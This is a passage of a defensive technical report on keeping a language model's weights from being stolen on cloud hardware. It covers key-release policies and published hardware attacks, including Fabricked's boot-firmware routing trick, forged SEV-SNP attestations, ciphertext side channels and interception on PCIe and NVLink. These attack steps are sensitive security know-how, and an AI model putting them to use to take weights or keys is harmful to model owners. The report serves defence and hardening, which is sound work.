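Wherever the key service runs, it should release *K* only after the request passes every check in the table.

| Check | Theft if the check is missing |
|---|---|
| The certificate chain leads to the chip's manufacturer | The thief writes a false report, signs it with a homemade key and needs no TEE at all |
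| The certificates are unrevoked and the firmware is recent | The thief uses a genuine machine with a known flaw |
| The challenge is fresh | The thief replays a report from before a flaw was repaired |
| The measurement is on the approved list | The thief runs a program that prints *K* in a genuine TEE |
| Debug mode is off | The thief starts the approved program in debug mode and reads its memory |
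| The GPU evidence is valid | The host attaches a GPU without confidential mode and reads the weights there |
| The public key matches the one in the evidence | The host substitutes its own public key and opens the reply |
| The policy comes from a trusted source | The thief supplies a policy that approves the thief's own program |

Even a request that passes them all may carry a signature made with a stolen attestation key that the manufacturer has not yet revoked.

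AWS's key service can apply some of the checks itself. A sample policy from AWS lets a named role decrypt data only if the hash of the requesting image matches a listed value. When a request includes an attestation, the service encrypts its response with the public key in that attestation. AWS's *Condition keys for NitroTPM* describes similar conditions for whole virtual machines. These conditions concern the software on the virtual machine or enclave, so if the model runs on GPUs, the approved image should verify the GPUs' evidence before it requests *K*.

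On AWS, an enclave in debug mode reports a measurement of all zeros, whatever program it runs. Anjuna's *Updating the KMS policy to authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves*, a software vendor's guide, includes a sample policy that accepts this value for a first trial, but warns that debug enclaves should never get access to production secrets. If an engineer leaves the all-zero rule on the production key, any program in a debug enclave can satisfy it. Searching the policy for a long row of zeros takes a few seconds and would find the mistake.

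### Old images that still pass

A thief's key request can pass all these checks if the policy still approves an image that the owner knows is unsafe. Suppose version 1 of the inference server has a bug that lets a malformed request run code inside the TEE. The owner fixes the bug, approves version 2 and moves the server to it, but leaves version 1 on the approved list in case version 2 causes problems.

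A dishonest host operator who kept a copy of version 1 can start it again. The chip is genuine, the challenge is fresh, debug mode is off and the measurement is on the list, so the key service releases *K*. The operator then sends the malformed request and uses the bug to read *K* or the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack and describe its potential effect as devastating. Restricting the policy to named machines doesn't help, because the operator runs one of those machines.

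After repairing the running server, the owner therefore also has to remove the old measurement from the policy and stop every copy of the old version that already holds *K*. The same applies to firmware, so the policy should set a minimum version, and the owner should raise it after each security repair. Raising it may lock out machines that the provider has not yet updated, so owners will be tempted to wait, but the flaw stays usable until they raise it.

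Some policies accept any image the owner has signed, which saves listing every measurement. This makes old versions harder to retire, because the signature on version 1 remains valid after version 2 appears. The owner then needs a minimum version number or a list of withdrawn images. With an explicit list of measurements, the owner only has to delete the old version's measurement. In both cases, the safest fallback is an earlier version without known flaws. If none exists, the owner should accept an interruption rather than approve the vulnerable version again.

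### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

The Weight Custody Manifest puts the release policy in a signed file tied to the model, and is meant for owners who let customers run a model on the customers' own infrastructure. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, describes the specification, which has not yet reached version 1.0. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements and the required hardware evidence. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key service, both sign it.

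The key service also keeps its own record of which manifest to trust. Without that record, a thief could write a manifest, sign it with new keys and present it with the request. The signatures would be mathematically valid even though the thief had made them.

Requiring two signatures makes a policy edit harder, since an attacker with one stolen account can't produce a manifest that both parties have signed. But it doesn't protect the builder from the custodian, because someone with full control of the key service could change the record of trusted manifests, alter the program or read the stored key. A builder who doesn't trust the custodian with the weights should run its own key service or insist that the custodian's run inside a TEE.

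The specification also requires a server that already has *K* to renew its authorization at set intervals. If a renewal lapses, the server must stop serving the model and wipe the key. This lets the owner withdraw access after start-up, which a single check at start-up doesn't allow. It works only if the approved program carries out the instruction and the host can't delay the clock. Siddique cautions that a change of state in a Python program doesn't prove that the key has gone from memory. Renewal also makes it harder to keep the key service offline, because some service has to be available to grant each renewal.

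The public evidence for the standard concerns its logic. In Siddique's demonstration, the software released a placeholder key when the measurement was approved and refused when it had changed. Both requests used synthetic evidence, and the demonstration loaded no weights. Help Net Security reports that the public version runs the key service and the server in one ordinary Python process. Siddique describes the 91 public tests, which also use synthetic evidence, as a self-test rather than independent certification.

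### Refused requests, approvals and alarms

The owner can test the release policy by repeating the requests from a changed image and from an image in debug mode, both of which the key service must refuse. The owner can also add a request from every retired image, including those withdrawn for reasons other than security.

The owner should also send a decryption request, without attestation, from each administrator account and from the inference server's own account. The key service should refuse all of these requests. A valid request from the current image must succeed in the same session, since otherwise the refusals might only mean that the service is down.

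Software can look for some of the same mistakes continuously. Prowler, a tool that scans cloud accounts for unsafe settings, checks that every rule allowing decryption or other sensitive uses of an AWS enclave key has an attestation condition. It recognises these keys by a tag, the word "enclave" in their name or description, or an attestation condition already in the policy. It could therefore overlook an unlabelled key whose policy has no such condition, which is the most dangerous case. The owner should label the key and list its grants separately.

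Two people should approve any change that could affect who gets *K*, including edits to the key policy, new grants, additions to the approved list, updates to the key service and changes to the approval rule itself. The cloud account or key service has to enforce this rule, because an attacker with a stolen account can ignore an office procedure. A simple test is to have one administrator try to add a harmless rule to a test key without a second person's approval. If the change takes effect, an attacker needs only one stolen account to change who gets *K*.

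Every release of *K* and every change to the policy or the grants should also raise an alarm. The example deployment has one server, so each release should match a planned start of that server. A larger service can compare releases with server starts automatically. The logs should go to a separate account where the key's administrators can't delete anything.

If a release matches no known start, the owner should assume that a thief has *K* and check the storage logs at once. If nobody has copied the encrypted file, the owner can still protect the weights by encrypting them under a new key and deleting every copy of the old ciphertext. Otherwise, the thief probably has the weights. The owner can rehearse this response with a dummy file by having an administrator attempt the policy-edit theft and measuring how long the alarm takes to reach someone who can act on it.

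## A compromised hypervisor or host operating system

A thief who can't change the key policy may still take over the host. The thief could be an employee of the provider, or an intruder who broke out of another customer's virtual machine on the same server. On an ordinary server, control of the hypervisor is enough to steal the weights, because the hypervisor can read and write all the memory and registers of its guests, the virtual machines it runs. It can also pause a guest and save a snapshot, which is a normal management function.

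In the example deployment, the thief would take the snapshot while the server was loading the model. The snapshot would contain *K* and the part of the weights then being sent to the GPUs. The thief needs only *K* from the snapshot, because they can also copy the encrypted file.

### How AMD and Intel keep the hypervisor out

AMD's SEV-SNP relies on a small security processor, built into the main chip, that runs firmware signed by AMD. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain that this processor generates a separate encryption key for each virtual machine and loads the key into the memory controllers, where the hypervisor can't access it. The controllers encrypt data on its way to the memory chips and decrypt it on the way back. When a virtual machine pauses, the hardware encrypts its registers too, so a snapshot contains only ciphertext.

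Encryption alone doesn't stop tampering, because the hypervisor still controls which physical memory each guest address maps to. Without knowing the key, it could swap two encrypted pages or restore an old copy of one. SEV-SNP prevents this with the Reverse Map Table, which records the owner of each 4 KiB page and which the hardware checks before allowing an access. According to AMD's 2020 white paper, *AMD SEV-SNP*, this is meant to ensure that a guest reading a private page gets either the value it last wrote there or an error.

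The ownership table is stored in main memory. It has about 244 million entries per terabyte, some of which protect the table itself. The security processor must set up the table correctly before any confidential guest starts.

Intel's TDX does much of this work in software. The TDX module, a program signed by Intel, runs between the hypervisor and the guest in a processor mode that the hypervisor can't enter. The hypervisor has to go through the module to create a guest, give it memory or run it, and the module rejects requests that would break the isolation. The processor encrypts the guest's memory here too.

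In both designs, the hypervisor still schedules the guest and carries its disk and network traffic. It can stop the guest and observe when it runs and some of how it uses the hardware. Asad and colleagues say SEV-SNP does not protect against such side channels, bugs in the guest's own software, or invasive physical attacks. They also point out that SEV-SNP's design treats the provider's hypervisor as untrusted but relies on whoever houses the server not to attack the chips, and in most clouds the provider houses the server.

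AWS Nitro Enclaves, by contrast, include AWS's own hypervisor in the trusted computing base. An enclave is a separate virtual machine that takes its processor cores and memory from the virtual machine the customer rents, and the hypervisor must be trusted because it keeps the two apart. The table shows what a thief could read from the memory of the machine that decrypts the weights.

| What the thief controls | Ordinary virtual machine | SEV-SNP or TDX | Nitro Enclave |
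|---|---|---|---|
| The operating system of the rented virtual machine | Plaintext | Plaintext | Nothing |
| The provider's hypervisor | Plaintext | Ciphertext | Plaintext |

An enclave protects the weights from a thief who controls the rented machine's operating system, but not from one who controls the provider's hypervisor. AWS's limits on operator access make that hypervisor harder to take over, but they don't protect the weights once someone has done so.

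### Why breaking the CPU's protection also exposes the GPUs

In the example deployment, a thief who breaks the confidential virtual machine doesn't have to break the GPUs. The virtual machine has *K* and the plaintext weights before the GPUs do, and it holds the session keys that the GPUs use to authenticate their controller. A thief who controls the virtual machine can use those keys to send commands that the GPUs will accept, including one to copy the weights back.

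The server program can reduce what a thief finds by decrypting the file in small pieces, wiping each piece after passing it to the GPUs, and wiping *K* at the end. A thief who can only read the virtual machine's memory would then have to do so during start-up. These precautions don't stop a thief who can also write to that memory, because they can make the server run new code and retrieve the weights from the GPUs.

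A thief who can forge an attestation doesn't need to break into the running server. They can start their own program, present it to the key service as the approved one, and receive *K*. If the accelerator obtained *K* directly from the key service, breaking the virtual machine would not expose it, but the accelerator would have to attest to the key service and decrypt the file on its own.

### Fabricked

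In *FABRICKED*, a USENIX Security paper, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) of ETH Zurich showed that a host could defeat SEV-SNP before any guest started. They assume a thief who controls the hypervisor and the server's boot firmware but never touches the hardware. SEV-SNP should resist this attacker, since AMD treats both the hypervisor and the firmware as untrusted.

The attack exploits the internal network that carries data between the parts of an AMD server chip. The server sets that network's routing rules each time it boots.

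1. The security processor sets the routes to main memory. The boot firmware then sets the routes to devices, because these depend on the motherboard.
2. The boot firmware should next ask the security processor to lock the rules. Malicious firmware skips the request, and the security processor did not check that the lock was on.
3. When SEV-SNP starts, the security processor writes the ownership table to main memory. The chip compared these writes with the device routes first, so a device route that covered the table's addresses made the writes disappear.
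4. SEV-SNP reported a successful start, although the table still contained whatever the host had put there.

The host could then change the ownership table at will. The researchers used this in two attacks, the first of which turned on debugging for a guest. The security processor keeps an encrypted page of settings for each guest, and one setting controls whether the host may debug it. The host couldn't read this page, but it could now overwrite part of it, and each overwrite had an even chance of turning debugging on. Over 1,006 trials, this took a mean of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds, and never more than 21 attempts. The host could then have the security processor decrypt any of the guest's memory. The guest could not detect the change, and the key service's check for debug mode would not have caught it because the change came after attestation.

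The settings page also holds the guest's launch measurement. Every time the researchers started a modified image and replaced its measurement with that of a genuine image, they obtained a correctly signed attestation.

In the example deployment, either method would give the host *K*, although the researchers did not steal a model. The forged attestation would pass almost every check the key service makes, because the chip, the signature, the challenge and the public key would all be genuine. Only the firmware version would show that the machine was vulnerable.

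The tests used one Zen 5 processor from AMD's EPYC 9005 server series. The researchers had no suitable motherboard for the older Zen 3 and Zen 4 designs and did not try the attack on a commercial cloud. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes the flaw as affecting "some Zen 5-based products" but also lists fixes for Zen 3 and Zen 4 servers, so it is safest to assume that all three designs were vulnerable.

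AMD gave the flaw a severity score of 5.9 out of 10 and mentioned only a possible loss of integrity, although the researchers had also read the guest's memory. An owner who patches the highest-scoring flaws first could be late to patch this one.

The Fabricked attack may be harder for an intruder to carry out than for the cloud provider. Many motherboards accept only boot firmware signed by their manufacturer, which could stop someone who has taken over only the hypervisor. But large cloud providers often use their own motherboards and control the boot firmware, which SEV-SNP does not check.

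### Later breaks of SEV-SNP

AMD's notice attributes Fabricked to the missing check on the lock. Schlüter and colleagues also wanted the hardware to stop applying device routes to the security processor's memory traffic, but could not tell whether that would require a new generation of chips. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) soon described a related attack in *BREAKFAST*. The hypervisor could change the addresses of devices inside the chip, which again affected how the security processor's traffic reached main memory. They could make the security processor write values that they chose.

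Researchers have also attacked the ownership table in other ways. *Security Center*, a list of security notices from the server maker MiTAC Computing, includes a flaw that could let the hypervisor alter the table while the security processor was still setting it up. A February bulletin from AMD (2026) lists another flaw in the table's initialisation and one that could let an attacker return to older firmware.

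StackWarp, which became public in January 2026, corrupts the guest's stack pointer, the register that tracks where a running program keeps its working data. The host can therefore misdirect the guest's software without decrypting its memory. The researchers told SecurityWeek that an attacker could steal keys and passwords or gain lasting control of the guest. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD* (2026) lists EPYC servers from Zen 3 to Zen 5 as affected.

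In November 2026, researchers published two more attacks, Mior and Skyfall. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that both let a malicious host read data inside SEV-SNP guests, and that Mior can also alter memory and fake attestations.

| Attack | What the thief must control | What the thief gains | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | Hypervisor | Keys, passwords and control of the guest | Patches from July 2025, according to SecurityWeek |
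| Fabricked | Hypervisor and boot firmware | All guest memory, forged attestations | Boot firmware, November and December 2025 |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | Writes by the security processor | Firmware in a May 2026 bulletin from AMD (2026) |
| Mior | Hypervisor and boot firmware | Guest memory, forged attestations | Security-processor firmware, August 2026 |
| Skyfall | Hypervisor | Data in guest memory | Microcode (updatable processor code), August 2026 |

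The published results concern memory, keys and passwords rather than a stolen model, but any of these attacks that exposes *K* also exposes the weights.

A hostile host can also attack through data the guest expects from it. The guest's operating system reads descriptions of the hardware from tables supplied by the boot firmware, and these tables can contain small programs. BadAML, a 2025 attack by Takekoshi and colleagues, used these programs to insert code into the guest's kernel, the core of its operating system. The launch measurement does not cover the tables, so the attestation looked normal. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, recommend using SEV-SNP's privilege levels to isolate parts of the guest from one another. The owner should also build a guest image that ignores programs in the tables or restricts their access to memory.

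Most of these findings concern AMD, but that doesn't show that TDX is safer. Schlüter and colleagues also wanted to study Intel's chips but gave up because the mechanism that checks the boot configuration is proprietary and undocumented. They chose AMD partly because it had published documentation and source code. They also cite a review of TDX in which Google considered malicious boot firmware and found no weakness, but complained about the missing specifications and code.

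### The Milan chips that new firmware can't repair

A key service can usually rely on the firmware version in an AMD attestation because of how AMD derives its attestation keys. Each chip has a root secret set in its hardware. At boot, permanent code in the chip hashes that secret repeatedly and gives the firmware only the result for its own version. In simplified form, with *s*<sub>*v*</sub> as the secret for version *v* and *H* as the hash function:

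*s*<sub>255</sub> = root secret, and *s*<sub>*v*−1</sub> = *H*(*s*<sub>*v*</sub>)

Firmware with the secret for version 5 can hash it to compute the secret for version 4, but it can't reverse the hash to get the secret for version 6. A thief who breaks old firmware therefore can't forge an attestation from newer firmware.

This protection fails if the root secret leaks. Shen and Qin extracted it from AMD's EPYC 7003 (Milan) processors, the first to support SEV-SNP. They downgraded the firmware, used a flaw in how the chip decrypts it to run their own code on the security processor, and then exploited missing write protection on the fuses that store the secret. The attack needed only software, and the code is public. With the root secret, they could sign attestations for any firmware version, including versions AMD had not yet released.

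Shen and Qin reported the fuse flaw to AMD on 8 April 2026. Three weeks later, AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on an earlier vulnerability that was already public. But attackers can still use that vulnerability, because nobody can change the permanent boot code in chips already sold, and Milan doesn't prevent a return to the old firmware.

Requiring a minimum firmware version therefore does not protect Milan chips, and the key service should refuse their attestations. Otherwise, a thief could extract the root secret from their own Milan server and use it to forge attestations on any computer. Accepting attestations only from listed machines would stop that thief, but not a provider that operates a listed machine. Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips verify the firmware again after decrypting it, which blocks the first stage of the attack.

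### HyperTheft and patterns in encrypted memory

A host may also learn secrets from encrypted memory without breaking the encryption. SEV encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks and mixes each block with a value that depends on its address. For a plaintext *v* at address *a*, the ciphertext is

*c* = *P*(*v* ⊕ *m*) ⊕ *m*, where *m* = *T*(*a*)

Here *P* is the encryption under the guest's key and *T* turns the address into a mask. Nothing in the formula changes over time, so the same plaintext at the same address always gives the same ciphertext, as AMD confirms. A host that can read the ciphertext can therefore see whether a program has written the same value to an address twice. If a program copies the bits of a private key to that address one after another, the host can work out the key from the repeats.

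Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) used these repeats to steal the abilities of neural networks in *HyperTheft*. A model's weights stay unchanged in memory while it runs, so they cause no repeats, but its intermediate results do. The researchers trained another network on their own models to turn a record of the repeats into weights for a substitute model that did the same job as the original. The attack didn't require querying the original model or knowing its architecture.

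HyperTheft produced more than 8,000 sets of weights, most of which scored between 77 and 97 per cent on the victim's task. On the harder task of sorting images into ten classes, individual small substitutes scored 68 to 73 per cent, but 21 of them voting together scored 91 to 94 per cent, about as well as the original model.

These weights were not copies of the victims' weights. The victim models were small image classifiers and a model that predicted share prices. The researchers recovered only the attention layers of the vision transformer, the largest type of model they tested. For the smaller models, they simulated the observations because the tool for collecting real ones did not yet work with current SEV-SNP firmware. The experiments do not show that the method could reproduce a language model with 500 billion parameters. In the example deployment, the GPUs would also keep nearly all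 the intermediate results in their own memory, where the host could not watch for repeats.

The same leak is more dangerous to *K* because the protection of *K* in transit depends on a private key. Earlier attacks had used the leak to recover private keys from cryptographic software, where the secret is short and the program's code is public.

AMD has since added ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory. AMD's *SNPeek*, a response to research on side channels, says that Zen 5 processors have this feature and another that hides the guest's performance counters. Asad and colleagues write that a guest can require ciphertext hiding, but that the leak remains on older chips and wherever the feature is off. On Zen 5, an owner who requires the feature therefore closes the ciphertext route to a thief who controls only the host's software. Someone with physical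 access can still record ciphertext on the memory bus.

Other side channels remain. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) reports an attack that recovered the first-layer weights of a small network in an Intel SGX enclave by observing which memory the program used for different inputs. AMD's *TDXRay* describes a toolkit that traces the memory accesses of Intel TDX guests down to single cache lines, the small blocks in which a processor fetches data. An access trace can reveal a secret if the program's accesses depend on that secret, even though the trace does not include the contents of memory.

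Power readings could expose *K*, which is an AES key. According to AMD, researchers used the processor's power meter to extract bytes of AES keys from protected guests, and a setting in SEV-SNP can deny the hypervisor those readings. Decrypting the example file uses *K* on 62.5 billion blocks, which gives an observer many operations to measure. The owner should therefore require that setting and use cryptographic software whose timing and memory accesses don't depend on the key. Encrypting different parts of the file with different data keys would also leave fewer operations to measure for each key.

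AMD regards most such side channels as outside SEV-SNP's protection and leaves software developers to defend against them, so a model's owner can't rely on a firmware update to fix them.

### Minimum firmware versions

Confidential computing closes the hypervisor route only while the thief knows of no unpatched flaw in the TEE. Between January and November 2026, researchers published six software attacks that broke SEV-SNP's isolation or attestation, including the one on Milan. The minimum firmware version in the key policy is therefore part of the defence.

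For Fabricked, AMD's notice gives the lowest safe version that an attestation should report.

| EPYC series | Design | Lowest safe SNP firmware version | Fix released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7003 (Milan) | Zen 3 | 29, with an additional mitigation flag | 2 December 2025 |
| 8004 and 9004 | Zen 4 | 28 | 15 December 2025 |
| 9005 | Zen 5 | 5 | 26 November 2025 |

The version numbers are not comparable between series. If an owner applied the Zen 5 minimum of 5 to every machine, a vulnerable Zen 4 server with version 27 would pass. The policy therefore needs a separate minimum for each series. Later flaws such as Mior require higher minimums than these.

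The researchers reported Fabricked on 3 August 2025, and AMD released the Zen 5 fix 115 days later. AMD and the researchers kept the flaw secret for another 139 days, until 14 April 2026, so operators could update. An owner who waited for the announcement before raising the minimum would have accepted vulnerable servers throughout that time.

Secrecy about flaws also creates a problem peculiar to confidential computing. Schlüter and colleagues observe that cloud providers have to learn of a flaw before their customers do, although the provider may be the attacker. Owners should therefore raise the minimum firmware version they accept when AMD or Intel releases a new one, without waiting to learn what it fixes. They can do so only as fast as the provider updates its servers, and AMD sends its fixes to server manufacturers first. A contract that sets a deadline for installing new firmware would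 shorten the delay.

Raising the minimum doesn't protect a server that has already started. AMD's only listed fix for Fabricked is new boot firmware, so the provider has to restart the machine. The owner should start replacement servers on updated hosts, move the traffic to them and shut down the old ones.

### Weights served before the patch

Patching a flaw doesn't reveal whether someone has already used it. After Fabricked, the model's owner would have to consider every vulnerable host that had ever run the model, even in the months before August 2025, because someone else might have found the flaw first.

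If an attacker used a forged attestation to obtain *K*, the key service's records would show a release that matched no planned start. But a host that turned on debugging in the real server would cause no extra release and leave no trace in the guest, so clean records don't prove that the weights are safe.

Re-encrypting the weights under a new key still helps if the thief never copied the encrypted file, but in the example deployment, a malicious host fetched that file itself.

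The owner's next step depends on whom they suspect. If they trust the provider and worry about intruders, they can use the provider's records of firmware changes and administrator logins to check whether anyone had the necessary control. If they suspect the provider itself, those records are weak evidence, and the owner has to plan as if the weights may have been stolen.

If the theft of a model would do lasting harm, its owner should decide where to run it before deployment. The safest arrangement is to use confidential computing and run the model only on hosts that the owner or a trusted provider controls. A thief would then need both a way into the host and an unpatched flaw in the TEE, whereas the flaw alone is enough on a host that the owner doesn't trust.

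### Checking the host's view and the firmware rule

The owner can test the memory protection on the same type of server, using dummy weights. A program in a virtual machine writes a random 32-byte sequence to memory, and an engineer with full control of the host saves the virtual machine's memory and searches it for the sequence. The search should find the sequence if the virtual machine is ordinary, but not if it is confidential. Without this comparison, a failed search might only mean the engineer saved the wrong memory. The test can detect protection that is switched off or misconfigured, but not an unknown flaw in the chip.

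To test the firmware rule without an outdated server, the owner can guard a dummy key with a copy of the policy and set each minimum in that copy one version above what the current servers report. The key service should then refuse all of them. The owner should also request the dummy key from a Milan machine and from a guest that doesn't require ciphertext hiding, and both requests should fail. Each time AMD or Intel publishes a security bulletin, the owner should compare its version numbers with those in the live policy.

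## Interception on networks and on the links between chips

A thief may not need to break into the server if they can copy the weights as they travel to it or between the chips inside it. In the example deployment, the file crosses a network from the bucket, and the key crosses another from the key service. Inside the server, the weights travel from the CPU to the GPUs over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its add-on devices. The GPUs exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's faster link between its own chips. A larger service may also send data between servers.

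Protection on these links depends partly on the GPU generation. Hopper, which includes the H100, was NVIDIA's first generation with a confidential mode, and Blackwell followed it.

| Link | What crosses it | Encryption on Hopper | Encryption on Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage to server | The encrypted file | The owner's file encryption | The same |
| Key service to TEE | *K* | Wrapping under the TEE's temporary public key | The same |
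| CPU to GPU, over PCIe | All the weights, at start-up | Session keys | The same |
| GPU to GPU, over NVLink | Mostly intermediate results | None | NVLink encryption |
| Server to server | Depends on the serving software | Only what the owner's software adds | The same |

### The file and the key on the network

Someone who taps the network between the bucket and the server gets the ciphertext *C*, which the design assumes a thief can copy. The owner's file encryption closes this route, and the TEE adds no protection until the server decrypts the file. Most storage services also send files over TLS, the protocol that secures websites. TLS alone would not be enough, because it would leave the weights in plaintext in the bucket and wherever the connection ended.

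Delivering the key needs more care. Some systems use attested TLS, in which a TEE presents its attestation while setting up the connection, so that the other side knows what software it is talking to. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert such connections, so that the client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. SC Media lists Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast among the affected products. The flaw, CVE-2026-33697, has a high severity rating.

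If a key service checks the attestation and then sends *K* as an ordinary message over the connection, a thief who has diverted the connection can steal *K*. The thief forwards the genuine server's attestation but holds the connection's encryption keys, so the check passes and the thief can read *K*.

In the reference design, the same thief would receive only Enc<sub>*p*</sub>(*K*), which is *K* encrypted with the public key in the genuine server's signed report. The diversion attack therefore threatens designs that rely on the connection to protect *K*, but should not by itself expose a wrapped key. The reported tests concerned connections, so this conclusion is an inference from the design.

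The inference fails if the key service takes the public key from the connection's certificate instead of the signed report, or if the thief has extracted the temporary private key from the TEE. Wrapping also doesn't establish where the server is. SC Media attributes the flaw to the protocol's focus on the integrity of the software rather than the location of the server. A signed report has the same limitation, so the policy still has to list the permitted machines.

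### Hermes and the unprotected PCIe link

In 2021, before GPUs had a confidential mode, Zhu and colleagues demonstrated Hermes, an attack on an unprotected PCIe link. *CloakLM* describes how a device on the link recorded the packets passing between the host and the GPU. The packets contained memory addresses as well as data, and the software usually loaded a model's layers in order into neighbouring parts of memory. From the recorded packets, the attack recovered the architecture and weights of neural networks without any loss of accuracy. It needed no software on the victim's machine and left no trace in the system logs.

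*CloakLM* repeated the attack in emulation, by recording transfers in software and reconstructing the PCIe traffic from them. This again produced an exact copy of the model, a network that sorted inputs into two classes. Shuffling the order in which the layers loaded cut the copy's accuracy from about 90 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. But the weights still crossed the link in plaintext, and shuffling is meant only to make reconstruction harder. It could help on GPUs without a confidential mode, but it is a poor substitute for encryption.

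A language model's weights cross PCIe when the server starts and then stay in GPU memory. A thief therefore has little time to intercept them, but one who controls the host can restart the server and record the next load.

### How the CPU and GPU protect the weights in transit

A GPU normally fetches data directly from the computer's memory, but a confidential virtual machine's private memory is closed to outside devices. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) used experiments, NVIDIA's patents and the public parts of its software to piece together how NVIDIA works around this on the H100.

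1. At start-up, NVIDIA's driver inside the virtual machine and a control processor on the GPU agree on a shared master secret. They derive 44 keys from it, with separate keys for different tasks and directions.
2. To send data, the virtual machine encrypts it in private memory and puts the ciphertext in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the GPU and the host can both read.
3. The GPU copies the ciphertext from the buffer, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory.
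4. Both sides advance a counter after each transfer. If the host puts an old message back in the buffer, the check fails.

The virtual machine must also verify that the GPU it shares keys with is genuine. The software that checks the GPU's attestation uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, so a compromised driver can't supply a false one. The virtual machine can then switch the GPU to its ready state.

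In confidential mode, a firewall on the GPU also denies the host direct access over PCIe to the protected region of the GPU's memory. On an ordinary GPU, the host can read the memory and control registers through address ranges that the GPU exposes on the link. *CloakLM* reports that a thief could extract a 48 GB model over PCIe from an unprotected GPU in about 45 seconds.

Gu and colleagues tested part of this firewall by reading the H100's entire 16 MB range of control registers, four bytes at a time. In ordinary mode, 7.94 per cent of the reads returned a non-zero value, compared with 0.02 per cent in confidential mode. Confidential mode still left 1,042 locations readable, and there is no public explanation of what most of them do. The researchers have asked NVIDIA to document them.

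### What the H100 tests found on six data paths

NVIDIA added this protection to software that already moved data in several ways, each of which needed its own changes. Gu and colleagues identified six such data paths and examined them on a single H100 attached to an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine.

| Data path | What the protection covers | What the host can still see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Contents of commands and replies | Headers and queue positions, which it can also alter |
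| Memory transfers through that processor | Contents | Timing, which separates large transfers from small ones |
| Reports of memory errors | Contents | A pointer that moves whenever an error occurs |
| Memory shared between CPU and GPU | Most commands and data | Queue positions and completion signals on the channel that sets up the others |
| Wiping GPU memory | Commands, against alteration | The commands, and completion signals that it can also alter |
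| CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on GPUs | Not confirmed, because the software is closed | Not confirmed |

The host can use the exposed headers to follow the GPU's activity, and it may be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands by altering queue positions. None of the exposed items contains weights or session keys, but the sizes and timing of transfers might help a thief work out the model's architecture.

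The completion signals for memory wiping matter more, because a false signal might make the driver treat memory as erased when it still contains weights. This risk is limited because, according to Gu and colleagues, the GPU can also reset itself, which erases its memory and session keys before that memory becomes visible to the host.

The weights travel along the CUDA path, which the researchers could not inspect. They saw the CUDA software collect the keys for encrypted transfers and call a standard encryption library, and inferred that it encrypts weights before putting them in the staging buffer. They present this inference as reasoned speculation.

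*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* offers some evidence that data is encrypted between the CPU and GPU. While a B200 GPU returned 8.25 GiB of data to the CPU, the benchmark recorded 17,505 calls to the decryption function, covering 8.44 GiB. Weights travel in the other direction, from CPU to GPU. Those transfers ran at about 10 GB/s, which is plausible if a single processor core was doing the encryption, since that core could encrypt at most 13.9 GB/s.

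On this evidence, confidential mode closes the PCIe route on both generations if the CUDA software encrypts all the weights, the image checks the GPU's attestation, and the session keys stay in the virtual machine and the GPU. A thief who records the traffic then can't decrypt it, because no outside service holds the keys. But this conclusion depends on closed-source software, so an owner has good reason to test it.

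### NVLink on Hopper and Blackwell

The first software releases for the H100 let a confidential virtual machine use only one GPU. NVIDIA later added a mode called Protected PCIe, which supports several. Gu and colleagues, citing an NVIDIA presentation, report that this mode encrypts PCIe traffic but leaves NVLink traffic in plaintext for speed. They warn that someone who can intercept traffic on NVLink or at its switches may be able to read or alter it. They could not test this because their server did not support confidential mode on several GPUs.

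How much a thief gains by intercepting traffic between GPUs depends on the serving software. During normal inference, each GPU keeps its share of the weights and sends only intermediate results to the others. But some software reads the weight file on one GPU and distributes the weights over NVLink, or moves parts of a mixture-of-experts model between GPUs to balance the load. In either case, weights would cross the link.

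Intermediate results could also help a thief who never sees the weights. If a layer only multiplied its input *X* by a matrix *W*, its output would be *Y* = *WX*, and a thief who recorded enough independent inputs and their outputs could solve for *W*. Real language models apply non-linear steps between the points where GPUs exchange data, which would make the calculation much harder. The records would still reveal far more about each layer than the model's final answers do.

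On Hopper, confidential computing leaves weights exposed to anyone who can tap NVLink while the weights cross it. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) say in *Confidential LLM Inference* that secure communication between H100s has to go through the host instead, which is slower.

Blackwell closes this gap within a server if NVIDIA's encryption works as described. NVIDIA says its HGX B200 and B300 systems encrypt NVLink traffic. The public tests of this feature measure its speed, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* explicitly assumes the encryption is secure.

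Using a smaller number format can undo this advantage. The example model needs 125 GB on each of eight GPUs, which is too much for an H100 with 80 GB. Storing each weight in 8 bits would reduce that to 62.5 GB, so the model would fit on eight H100s. An owner who switched to H100s to save money would give up encryption on NVLink.

### Traffic between servers and within a rack

The example model fits in one server, but larger models may need several, and some services process prompts on one server and generate answers on another. Confidential mode does not encrypt traffic between these servers, including, as *CloakLM* notes, traffic between racks over InfiniBand or Ethernet, the usual data-centre networks. One server without a TEE also breaks the protection for the whole group.

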